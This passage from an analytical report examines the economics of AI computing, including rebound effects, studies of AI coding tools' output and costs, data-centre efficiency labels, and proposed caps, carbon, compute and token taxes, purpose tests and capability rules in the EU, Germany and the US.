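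Employers do eventually respond to costs, which supports the economists' argument, but here the response took about a year and was crude. A cap on tokens, like a leaderboard, takes no account of what the tokens achieved. Charging each team for its own use would probably work better, because a team that had to pay would drop its least useful tasks first.

**External costs.** Suppose the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and each tonne does $200 of damage. Each kilowatt-hour then does 8 cents of damage. Charging for that damage would add about 6 percent to a data centre's annual cost, which would change few decisions about which tasks to run. This estimate leaves out water use and the strain on local grids. For most workloads, the larger external costs come from the output, such as the fraudulent plays on Deezer or the hours colleagues spend checking bad drafts.

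### What the proof-of-useful-work models add

A price below cost leads people to buy things that are worth less than they cost to make. Two models of cryptocurrency mining quantify this effect. In Hull and Sattath's model, miners switch to useful calculation, which the mining reward subsidizes.

In the worked example, the subsidy raises the quantity of useful computing from 1 unit to 1.5. The extra half unit costs 0.5 to produce but is worth only about 0.46 to its buyers, a loss of 0.04. But miners no longer spend 0.25 on useless calculation, so welfare rises by about 0.21, even though electricity use rises by 0.25.

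That sum leaves out pollution. In this example, the switch lowers welfare if each dollar of electricity causes more than 83 cents of damage. Under the assumptions above, a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents and causes 8 cents of damage, which is 96 cents per dollar of electricity, so the switch would lower welfare. But the example treats electricity as the only cost of computing. In an AI data centre, electricity is about 7 percent of the cost, so the same damage is far smaller relative to the value of the work.

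*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) analyses a similar market in which the useful work is AI inference. Pass did the research while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, and a new cryptocurrency network named Pearl uses the technique. The price of inference depends on θ, the ratio of mining rewards to spending on inference. If the proofs add 30 percent to the computing, the price falls below the cost of inference without proofs only when θ is above 0.3. At θ = 0.5, customers pay 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87 percent, of that cost.

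If the dollar value of the reward stays the same, useful mining always yields higher welfare than ordinary mining. Pass prefers to hold θ constant, because a currency that people use to pay for inference should gain value as inference sales grow. The subsidy then grows with the market, and with a constant elasticity ε above 1, useful mining yields higher welfare only if θ is below 1 ÷ (ε − 1).

For an elasticity of 2, that limit is 1. The table shows this case with no overhead, and its amounts are relative to the market's size before the subsidy.

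| θ | Price | Inference bought | Cost of the extra inference | Its worth to buyers | Loss | Mining waste avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At θ = 1, the loss on inference that people would not have bought at full cost exactly cancels the saving on mining. Total computing doubles from 2 units to 4, but society is no better off. At θ = 2, society loses 2 units.

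These results are theoretical and include no data on how buyers of inference respond. But the arithmetic in the first six columns applies to any service that sells below cost, including a free chatbot that investors pay for. A chatbot replaces no useless mining, so its last column would be zero and any subsidy would be a loss on this measure. A provider might still justify the subsidy if people learn something of lasting value from early use or if that use helps to improve the product.

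### More code and slightly more software

Software is the best place to compare activity with output, because programmers leave records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

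| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, while releases rose 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to publish, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They put the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort at 0.25. If the two mattered equally at some stage, doubling the code alone would raise output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

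Publishing an app also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the older software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. The data don't show whether the additional apps are worse or users need longer to find them.

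The study is incomplete evidence of value because it measures quality only through ratings and downloads and misses software that companies write for their own use. The number of releases may also understate the gain, since one release can contain more improvements than it used to.

### One company's token bill

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers some of that missing software. It followed 802 developers at one company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company bought AI coding tools with no limit on tokens.

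By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attribute at least a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase, which affected all developers at once, also came from AI.

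Checks found few signs that staff were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Quality did not visibly collapse either, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. The number of reversals per developer still rose 1.4-fold because there were many more changes to reverse. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew to cover 84 percent by the end. Defects that take months to appear would not show up in these figures.

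Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request.

Whether the company gained depends on what the extra work was worth, which He and colleagues don't claim to measure. A rough estimate can assume that a developer costs $15,000 a month. Getting 46 percent more pull requests by hiring would then cost $6,900 a month per existing developer, eight times the token bill. The additional pull requests would be worth their token cost if they were worth about 12 percent as much as ordinary ones. In the GitHub study, pull requests rose 150 percent and releases rose 30 percent, so each additional pull request added about a fifth as many releases as an ordinary one. If releases are a fair guide to value and the two groups are comparable, both large assumptions, the additional pull requests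 were worth more than their tokens cost.

That estimate is close enough to the threshold that the answer could change. If the monthly bill were $7,500, as it is for the heaviest spenders, the same gain in output would justify it only if the additional work were worth more than ordinary work. The company is also an unusually favourable setting for AI because it has many new code projects, and the gain in its older ones was small and statistically uncertain.

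Evidence from other companies is weaker. ABC News reports that costs at many workplaces have risen without a matching rise in productivity, but it relies on the views of consultants, analysts and executives, some of whom sell competing products. Vincent Gusdorf, who heads AI analytics at the credit-rating company Moody's, said, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." That is plausible and consistent with the app store figures, but the quote gives no estimate of how often this happens.

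### Metrics of useful work

The Green Grid, the industry group that popularised PUE, also proposed a metric that puts useful work into the ratio:

data centre energy productivity = useful work completed ÷ total energy the data centre used

Useful work is the total value of the tasks that finish during the measurement period. The operator assigns each task a value, which is multiplied by a factor that falls if the result arrives late. Idle servers can improve PUE, but they can't improve this score because they use energy without finishing any tasks.

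The difficulty is that the operator chooses how much each task is worth. Suppose a site processes 1,000 invoices and 10 sales forecasts with 3 megawatt-hours. If the operator counts an invoice as 1 and a forecast as 50, useful work is 1,500 and the score is 500 per megawatt-hour. If a forecast counts as 10, the score is 367. An organisation can use the metric to track its own work over time, but the metric can't rank organisations that chose different values. A cloud company usually doesn't know what its customers are running, so it has little basis for assigning values. An operator that sends fraudulent emails could give them a high value and score very well, since the metric has no term for harm to others.

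Under outcome-based pricing, the market sets the value of a task instead. Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for each question the agent resolves, whereas with token pricing the customer also pays for failed attempts. A seller that charges $1 per resolved question and spends 10 cents on each attempt loses money if fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds, so it has a reason not to run hopeless tasks.

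Outcome pricing works best when both sides can see whether the task succeeded. A customer who gives up in frustration may look the same as one who got an answer, and it is hard to tell whether a strategy memo succeeded. The cost of checking matters too. In the sales notes example, a company that had to pay for the checking would spend $2.50 on it for every useful note, which is more than the $2 the note is worth, so it would refuse the notes at any price. If somebody else bears the cost of checking, outcome pricing doesn't prevent the loss.

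A company can also sample its own work. If staff check 200 randomly chosen notes and find 40 correct and useful, the success rate is 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Even the top of that range is below the 26.5 percent needed to break even at the lower compute price. At $0.50 a note, this audit would cost perhaps $100 in staff time, and it would also show which kinds of task do better than average.

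### Energy savings in other sectors

AI companies and some researchers argue that AI's electricity use is justified by the energy it can save in buildings, factories and transport. The IEA, for example, estimates that proven uses could save 3 percent of final energy consumption by 2035. In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), including engineers at King's College London, asked what happens when cheaper operations also lead to more activity.

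For existing activity, their calculation is

change in energy = energy that AI affects × [(1 − saving per unit of activity) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1]

If AI cuts the energy needed per delivery by 20 percent, energy use falls only if deliveries grow by less than 25 percent. Using data on occupations and energy use, He and colleagues estimated how much U.S. energy use depends on work that AI could change. They then drew 10,000 combinations of savings and growth from ranges based on earlier research. One Q is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 terawatt-hours.

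| Sector | Change in energy use at full adoption | Range covering 90% of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −0.22 Q | −0.50 to +0.08 |
| Industry | +1.25 Q | +0.49 to +2.19 |
| Freight and commercial transport | +1.12 Q | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Total | +2.16 Q | +0.52 to +4.12 |

American data centres used about 0.6 Q of electricity in 2023. The comparison understates the energy data centres would use if AI were fully adopted, since that would require many more of them. It also adds electricity to gas and petrol by energy content, which leaves out the additional fuel needed to generate the electricity.

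The signs in the table depend mostly on assumptions about demand. He and colleagues scale the growth in activity by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. Energy use rises in a sector when the factor passes roughly 0.8, so the chosen ranges nearly determine the sign before any values are drawn. They say that the share of draws agreeing on a sign is not a probability, and that no rebound estimates specific to AI exist for these sectors.

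For transport, the central result implies that a 20 percent saving per unit would come with about 65 percent more activity. That is far larger than the rebound economists have measured for drivers, but it is possible because a driverless truck saves wages as well as fuel, which lowers the price of freight much more than saving fuel alone would. A more cautious version of the model halves the total to 1.08 Q, and a quarter of full adoption gives about 0.54 Q. At most, the study shows that savings elsewhere may be much smaller than engineers expect, and could be negative. Even then, the extra freight would be worth something to the people who ordered it.

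Most research on AI's environmental effects doesn't consider this possibility. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, including 523 on the environment. Of those 523, 82 percent presented AI's effects as positive, but only 11 percent examined wider consequences such as rebound. Among studies of particular applications, 92 percent were positive, compared with 53 percent of those that examined wider consequences. Luna Carmeno and colleagues point out that researchers often choose applications designed to help the environment, which would produce optimistic results even if AI as a whole increased energy use.

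A saving counts when it has been measured against what would have happened without AI, and the energy used by the computing and by any extra activity the saving led to has been subtracted. Suppose software that controls a building's heating cuts energy use by 100 megawatt-hours a year. The owner responds by opening for longer, which uses 20 megawatt-hours, and the software uses 1. The net saving is 79 megawatt-hours, and it counts only toward the heating software. It doesn't justify a video clip that another customer generates on the same chips.

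## Whether to regulate efficiency, total activity or the value of the use

Governments can respond to the growth of AI by setting efficiency standards, limiting or taxing total activity, or deciding which uses to allow. The same improvement in AI software has a different effect under each policy.

### One efficiency gain under each policy

In this example, buyers start with one unit of tokens, which takes one unit of compute to produce and costs $1. A new method then halves the compute per token. Compute is the only cost, sellers pass on the whole saving, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 at every price. Without a policy, the price falls to $0.50, tokens rise to 2.83 units (2 to the power 1.5) and total compute rises to 1.41 units.

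A cap on compute at the old total allows two units of tokens. Buyers want exactly that many at $0.63 each, so the shortage raises the price to that level. A tax of $0.13 per unit, about 26 percent of the new unit cost, leads to the same price and total.

| Policy | Price | Tokens | Compute | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Standard that forces a further 10% cut in compute per token | $0.45 | 3.31 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
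| Standard that cuts PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 | $0.49 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Cap on compute at the old total | $0.63 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tax of 26% of the new unit cost | $0.63 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Purpose test that refuses a fifth of tokens | $0.50 | 2.26 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

An efficiency standard has no effect if the new method already meets it. A stricter standard that forces a further cut in compute per token makes total compute rise even more, because tokens become cheaper.

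A standard for the building's efficiency is better at reducing electricity use. If electricity is about 10 percent of the cost at an inefficient site, cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 lowers electricity use by a quarter but the price by only 2.5 percent, so the rebound is small. But the operator can make that saving only once. If compute per token halved again, electricity use would still reach 1.56 times the original level.

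The figures for the purpose test assume that chips are available for everyone who wants them. If every chip is busy, approved users use the capacity that refused users would have used. The test then changes which uses occur but leaves total compute the same.

The elasticity of 1.5 is assumed, and short-run evidence from OpenRouter suggests a lower figure. At an elasticity of 0.8, total compute would fall by 13 percent without any policy, and the cap would have no effect.

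A cap and a tax also differ when the government guesses the elasticity wrong. In the table below, the government has set a 26 percent tax because it expects an elasticity of 1.5.

| Actual elasticity | Compute with no policy | Compute with the tax | Price above cost under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 41% |

The cap fixes the total but lets the price vary, so it suits a hard limit, such as the capacity of a local grid. The tax suits damage that grows steadily with each additional unit, as carbon damage roughly does, because it fixes the price per unit and lets the total vary.

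If compute is held at the old total, buyers also give up 0.83 units of tokens, which would have been worth about $0.46 to them and cost $0.41 to supply. The difference is about 12 percent of the supply cost, so the cap is worthwhile only if the avoided compute would have done more than 12 cents of damage per dollar. Carbon damage at $200 a tonne is about 6 cents per dollar of data-centre cost. A 6 percent tax would cover it, and total compute would still rise by about 30 percent. So climate damage alone doesn't justify holding compute at the old total in this example, though strain on the grid or harm from the output might.

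### Efficiency standards

The European Union regulates data centres mainly through reporting requirements. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires public reporting from sites with a power demand above 500 kilowatts, according to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards EU data centres*. On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that uses these reports to rate the sites. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, and the first labels should appear in 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports.

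A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) would have the EU's database generate each data centre's label automatically from data that operators already submit. In the draft's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), the energy class depends only on PUE, with an A for 1.15 or less and a G for anything above 1.9. A site with 1 megawatt of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.3 would therefore get a C while drawing 1.3 megawatts, and a site with 200 megawatts of equipment and a PUE of 1.1 would get an A while drawing 220. The Commission published a revised draft in July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), so the final classes may differ.

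The strongest argument for efficiency rules is that they reduce waste without anyone having to decide which computing is worthwhile. A company that rents server space often can't tell how efficient the building is, and a label helps it choose. The rebound effect is also small.

The main objection to regulating efficiency is that total use can keep rising. The Commission estimates in its draft that improving PUE from 1.6, roughly the European average, to 1.2 cuts a site's electricity use by 25 percent. A 25 percent cut in the 68 terawatt-hours that EU data centres used in 2024 would save 17 terawatt-hours, but the IEA expects their use to grow by 46 terawatt-hours by 2030.

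The EU also wants the sector to grow. Its planned Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years through simpler permits and possibly state aid, on condition that sites are efficient, according to Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026). If computing capacity tripled while every site's PUE improved from 1.6 to 1.2, electricity use would rise 2.25-fold. The same growth at a PUE of 1.6 would use a third more electricity, which is a good reason to have the standard, but the standard doesn't limit growth.

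The rating sets no minimum standard. The Commission is preparing minimum performance standards separately, and The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that they would cover both existing and new sites. A consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and a proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, has already objected to the rating in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). A site in southern Spain does need more cooling than one in Finland. The Commission says it aims to help people compare data centres in the same region, which partly answers the geographic objection.

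Germany already has binding limits in its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, and the government wants to loosen them. Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* (2026), by a German law firm, sets out the changes that the cabinet approved on 24 June 2026:

| Rule | Current law | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of existing sites from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| PUE of existing sites from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
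| PUE of new sites | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years |
| All electricity matched with renewable supply | From 2027 | From 2030 |
| Reuse of energy at new sites, mainly as heat | 10%, rising to 20% for sites opening from July 2028 | Same targets, with exemptions where connecting to a heat network isn't viable |

The 2030 change would let an existing site use 7.7 percent more electricity for the same computing. The bill reached parliament in September, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor* (2026), and was still pending in late October. Oder (2026) reports in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that industry and environmental groups disagreed sharply before a committee hearing. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, asked for further changes to make the rules practical and consistent across Europe. Burtscher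 (2026) argues in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* that the government is giving in to large technology companies when it should be limiting energy use.

Operators reasonably complain that annual PUE depends partly on how heavily customers use their servers, which a landlord can influence only through contracts. Gleiss Lutz would have preferred a test of the building's design. That would be more predictable for operators, but a well-designed site could then run badly without breaking the rule. Neither version of the law limits how much computing a site does, so meeting Burtscher's demand would require a different instrument.

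### Limits on totals

The ecological economist Blake Alcott argued in *Impact caps* (2010) that governments should cap resource use or pollution directly. He reasoned that population, affluence and technology affect one another, so a policy that reduces the impact of one can lead to growth in another. Wiesner and colleagues draw on Alcott when they suggest limiting the total energy available to data centres, or giving people and institutions "compute budgets".

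A cap is the strongest protection against backfire because it holds whatever the elasticity is. It ensures sustainability only if it is low enough and covers all the activity that matters, although Wiesner and colleagues say that caps do so by definition.

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps emissions from power stations and large industrial plants, and companies trade permits under the cap. When a data centre in the EU uses more electricity, the price of permits should rise and other emitters should cut back, so total emissions rise much less than a calculation for that site alone would suggest.

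For data centres, the nearest examples are local limits on construction. Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2025 that Ireland and the Netherlands had stopped new construction in some regions because of strain on the grid. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites a count by CNBC. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents pointed to electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

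These limits make sense for local harms, because a site that goes elsewhere takes its noise and water use with it. They do much less for national or world totals. If a county refuses a 100-megawatt site and the developer builds 80 megawatts elsewhere in the country, national demand falls by only 20 megawatts. A limit on grid connections also restricts power, not computing. If new chips do 40 percent more calculation per joule each year, an owner who keeps upgrading could nearly double the computing on the same connection in two years.

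Critics also object that a cap ignores value, so a hospital and a fraudster compete for the same capacity. Economists usually reply that permits should be tradable, since buyers with valuable uses will pay more for them. But a high bid reflects what the use is worth to the bidder, not to society, and fraud can be very profitable, so a hospital with a fixed budget may be outbid.

The way a government distributes the rights under a cap also determines who gets the extra money. In the example above, the cap pushes the price 26 percent above cost. If the government only bans new sites, the owners of existing ones keep that margin. If it auctions the rights, the public gets the money, as it would under a tax.

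### Taxes on carbon, compute and tokens

A carbon price charges for emissions and leaves people to decide how to reduce them. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that carbon prices have been too low to change practice in AI. Rough figures support this. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a price of $80 a tonne would add about 2.6 cents to each dollar of data-centre cost. At an elasticity of 1.5, total compute would fall by about 4 percent.

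A carbon price works mainly by making coal and gas more expensive than cleaner power, so it could cut a data centre's emissions a great deal while hardly changing how much computing it does. That makes it a good policy for reducing emissions, though a poor one for reducing AI use.

A tax on compute would reduce AI use more directly, because compute is most of the cost of a token. It would also reward efficiency, since a provider that halves its compute per token halves its tax per token. But like any price, it would eliminate the uses that buyers will pay least for. Wiesner and colleagues expect a high enough tax to leave only applications with a correspondingly high social value, but personalised advertising could survive a tax that ended a charity's free translation service.

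Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens for a different reason in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They worry that automation will shrink governments' income from taxes on wages, lower living standards and concentrate wealth in the few countries that host AI companies. The tax would be added to the customer's token bill as a percentage. It would apply only to final consumption, exempting purchases by one business from another, and only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. The paper presents the tax as a research agenda, not a finished policy.

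Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute because they want to tax the economic value that AI displaces. Suppose a model writes a website in 1,000 tokens and a new method halves the compute it needs. The website replaces as much human work as before, but a compute tax would fall by half. They say a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a tax that is a percentage of the bill. If the provider passes on the saving, both the bill and the tax halve.

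Irwin and colleagues also answer an objection they attribute to Jevons's argument, that a tax raising the price of AI would suppress useful growth because cheaper AI spreads through the economy and makes people better off. They reply that the tax could take effect only after AI produces transformative growth and companies' profits pass a threshold, which would let the Jevons effect happen first. They add that unemployment and inequality would be worse than higher prices.

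The reply shows that the tax isn't meant to limit total activity, because it would let use grow freely for years. A profit threshold would exempt a company that spends all its income on new data centres, however much compute it uses. The exemption for business purchases also removes much of the tax's effect. If a quarter of all compute served final consumers, a 10 percent tax on that quarter would mean total compute rose by a factor of 1.37 instead of 1.41.

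The exemption follows standard tax theory, under which governments should not tax what businesses buy from one another because such taxes distort production. But it conflicts with one reason for taxing automation, which is to stop the tax system from favouring software over workers. An employer deciding whether to replace its staff with an agent would owe no tax on the agent.

Higher prices also hurt people with small budgets most, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge. A government could return the revenue as equal payments to everyone, which would leave light users better off and still discourage heavy use.

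### Tests of purpose and value

A purpose test asks whether a use should happen at all. In June 2024 the French standards body AFNOR published a specification for "frugal" AI, the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*. An AI service counts as frugal if three conditions hold:

- Someone has shown that the job needs AI instead of a less resource-intensive solution.
- The companies that build, supply and use the system follow good practices for reducing its environmental impact.
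- People have questioned the need for the service beforehand, and its use aims to stay within the planet's environmental limits.

For example, a city that wants to send repair requests to the right department would first have to consider an online form with a list of categories. If the form works as well as a language model, the city doesn't need the model, however efficient it is. Assessing net social value requires this comparison with the best alternative, but standards for PUE or tokens per joule don't. The specification is voluntary, though, and an organisation that has already decided to buy AI has little reason to judge its own need strictly.

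*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report by the German Informatics Society, proposes making such tests compulsory. Developers would have to show that social benefits outweigh environmental harms and injustices before releasing a model, deploying it on a large scale or building major infrastructure. Independent review would replace self-reporting. The report is based on a literature review and six interviews, and it doesn't test how such assessments would work.

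Wiesner and colleagues propose reserving computationally heavy reasoning for uses that demonstrably improve human wellbeing. They would allow cancer research, climate modelling and renewable energy planning, and restrict holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment. Applicants would justify their uses using frameworks such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

The strongest argument for these proposals is that prices don't reveal which uses profit the buyer but harm everyone else. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI would help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. If that oil adds to world supply instead of replacing someone else's, burning it would add roughly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly three times the emissions from powering a 1-gigawatt data centre on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.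 A rule that covered only the computing would leave out nearly all of the damage. Kunkel and colleagues therefore want AI companies to report the emissions that their customers' uses cause.

A ten-minute review by someone paid $60 an hour costs $10, about 50 times the compute cost of one coding agent's task, so reviewing such tasks one at a time isn't sensible. A 100-megawatt data centre costs about $850 million a year by Epoch AI's figures, so a $1 million assessment would add about 0.1 percent to one year's cost. Schön and colleagues are right to apply their tests to large decisions. But the builder of a data centre often doesn't know what its customers will run, and the developer of a general model knows even less.

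Regulating AI by the value of its use would require someone to judge that value. Buyers know their own needs but ignore harm to others. Regulators can consider those harms, but they know less about each use and may favour established institutions. A citizens' panel might be fairer, though it could consider only broad categories. A category such as "holiday planning" would include both a short chat answer and an agent that searches hundreds of websites, which uses far more energy.

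Refusing uses judged worthless can lose more value than it saves when most proposed uses are worthwhile. For example, a reviewer might correctly judge 90% of worthwhile uses and 90% of worthless ones. If 90 of 100 proposed uses are worthwhile, the reviewer wrongly refuses 9 of them and rightly refuses 9 of the other 10, so half of the refusals are mistakes. If each worthwhile use gains $5 and each worthless one wastes $1, the refusals lose $45 and save $9. If only 10 of the 100 uses were worthwhile, the refusals would lose $5 and save $81.

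A test therefore works best on a category that is mostly harmful or worthless. The EU's AI Act takes this narrower approach by banning a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and leaving other uses legal. A ban requires the government to explain why a use is bad, whereas the Wiesner proposal would require each user of heavy reasoning to show that their use is good.

The burden of showing that a use is worthwhile would fall hardest on new uses, because nobody has evidence for them yet. A hospital could cite earlier trials, while an amateur trying something odd would have nothing to show. If a regulator wrongly turned the amateur away, few people would notice, because the invention would never exist. Wasteful uses that a regulator approved would be much more visible, so officials would have a reason to be too strict.

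Regulating AI by the value of its use could also restrict free expression. Entertainment includes satire, fiction and games, so a government that could ration computing for it would have some control over what people write. It could also decide that a campaign against its own policies has little social value. In the United States, courts apply their strictest review to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so a rule that rationed computing this way would probably face a constitutional challenge. Enforcing the rule would also require either reading people's requests or trusting how users describe them.

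An exemption for small users would reduce these problems. A threshold of 1 gigawatt-hour a year would exempt anyone who ran fewer than about 6.7 million coding-agent tasks a year. Governments can also apply purpose tests to their own decisions, such as what they buy and which data centres they subsidise. A ministry that declines to buy an unnecessary chatbot doesn't stop anyone else from using one. AFNOR's questions are probably most useful for these government decisions.

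### Rules on dangerous capability

The amount of computing a workload uses is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An attacker who runs 100 coding-agent tasks to break into a company's network uses about 15 kilowatt-hours, while a billion harmless chat answers use 340,000. A cap that raised prices by 26 percent would increase the cost of the attacker's compute from about $19 to $24. Someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars would hardly notice, but the same percentage increase might lead a teacher to stop making free worksheets.

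A limit on total energy wouldn't reliably prevent a lab from building a dangerous model either, because a leading lab could outbid others for the electricity. Thresholds on the compute used in a single training run are more useful as a trigger for testing, although they become less effective as training methods improve.

Members of the US Congress have proposed rules that target capability directly. None was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each of the three main proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

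- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
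- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce or reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The case for capability rules is that they address the source of the danger and apply to few companies. A developer could serve any number of harmless requests once its model had passed. In the example at the start of this section, total compute would still rise 1.41 times, because capability rules aren't meant to save electricity.

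One objection is that testers can miss abilities that users discover only after release. Liability gives a developer a reason to keep looking for them, and evaluators inside the company could see a model earlier than outsiders. Another objection is that approval delays useful models, including those that defenders use to find software flaws. Approving early access for defenders could shorten the delay, but the regulator would have to decide who counts as a defender.

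Capability rules do little about harm that comes from volume. The fake songs on Deezer don't need a dangerous model, and withholding payment from fraudulent streams deals with them better than licensing music generators would.

### Who holds the data and where activity can move

Each policy depends on a measurement that someone has to make and someone else has to trust.

| Policy | What it needs to measure | Who has the data | How activity could escape |
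|---|---|---|---|
| Building efficiency standard | Electricity entering the site and reaching the computers | Site operator | New sites open under looser rules |
| Limit on electricity | Total use at the meter | Grid company | Sites move to another region |
| Carbon price | Fuel burned | Power companies | Services run on cheaper, dirtier grids abroad |
| Compute tax or cap | Chip time | Cloud companies and owners of private machines | Computing moves abroad |
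| Token tax | Tokens or bills, by customer's country | Model providers, and partly cloud companies | Companies run open-weight models themselves |
| Purpose test | The use, its benefit and the best alternative | Mostly the user | Users misdescribe the purpose or go to a foreign service |
| Capability rule | What a model can do in tests | Developer | Someone publishes a similar model abroad |

A limit on electricity use is the easiest to check, because the grid company already meters it and has no reason to help a data centre cheat. Checking PUE requires a second reading inside the building. Operators also treat some of their data as commercially sensitive, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes confidentiality as one of the main problems with EU reporting so far.

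Token counts are much harder to check. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and customers never see hidden reasoning tokens. A provider could overcharge customers and underreport to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues suggest three stages of checks. Cloud companies, which already record how much computing their customers use, would first compare reported tokens with their own logs. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway has done for oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model.

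Irwin and colleagues concede that neither the comparison of logs nor the standard charge works reliably yet, so inspectors would need access to the provider's most valuable secrets. A percentage tax could avoid some of this by relying on the customer's bill, which sales-tax authorities already know how to audit. It would still miss a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues propose international registers of advanced chips to find such companies, but a register would not show what a company runs on its chips.

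AI services can move abroad more easily than most industries because requests and answers travel over the internet. If a country capped its own data centres, its people could keep using AI while the electricity demand moved to neighbouring countries. Taxing use at the customer's location, as the token proposal does, removes the benefit of moving the data centre. Kunkel and colleagues suggest extending carbon border charges, which the EU applies to imports such as steel, to digital services. The importing country would need to know where each request ran and how clean the electricity was, which even most customers of AI companies don't know.

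Foreign governments may also object. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs, because most of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could resist that pressure, and they cite the EU's data protection law and AI Act as precedents. Those laws show that the EU can regulate foreign companies over American opposition, but they are weaker evidence that countries could tax them, because a tax would take revenue from the companies and give the United States a more direct reason to retaliate.
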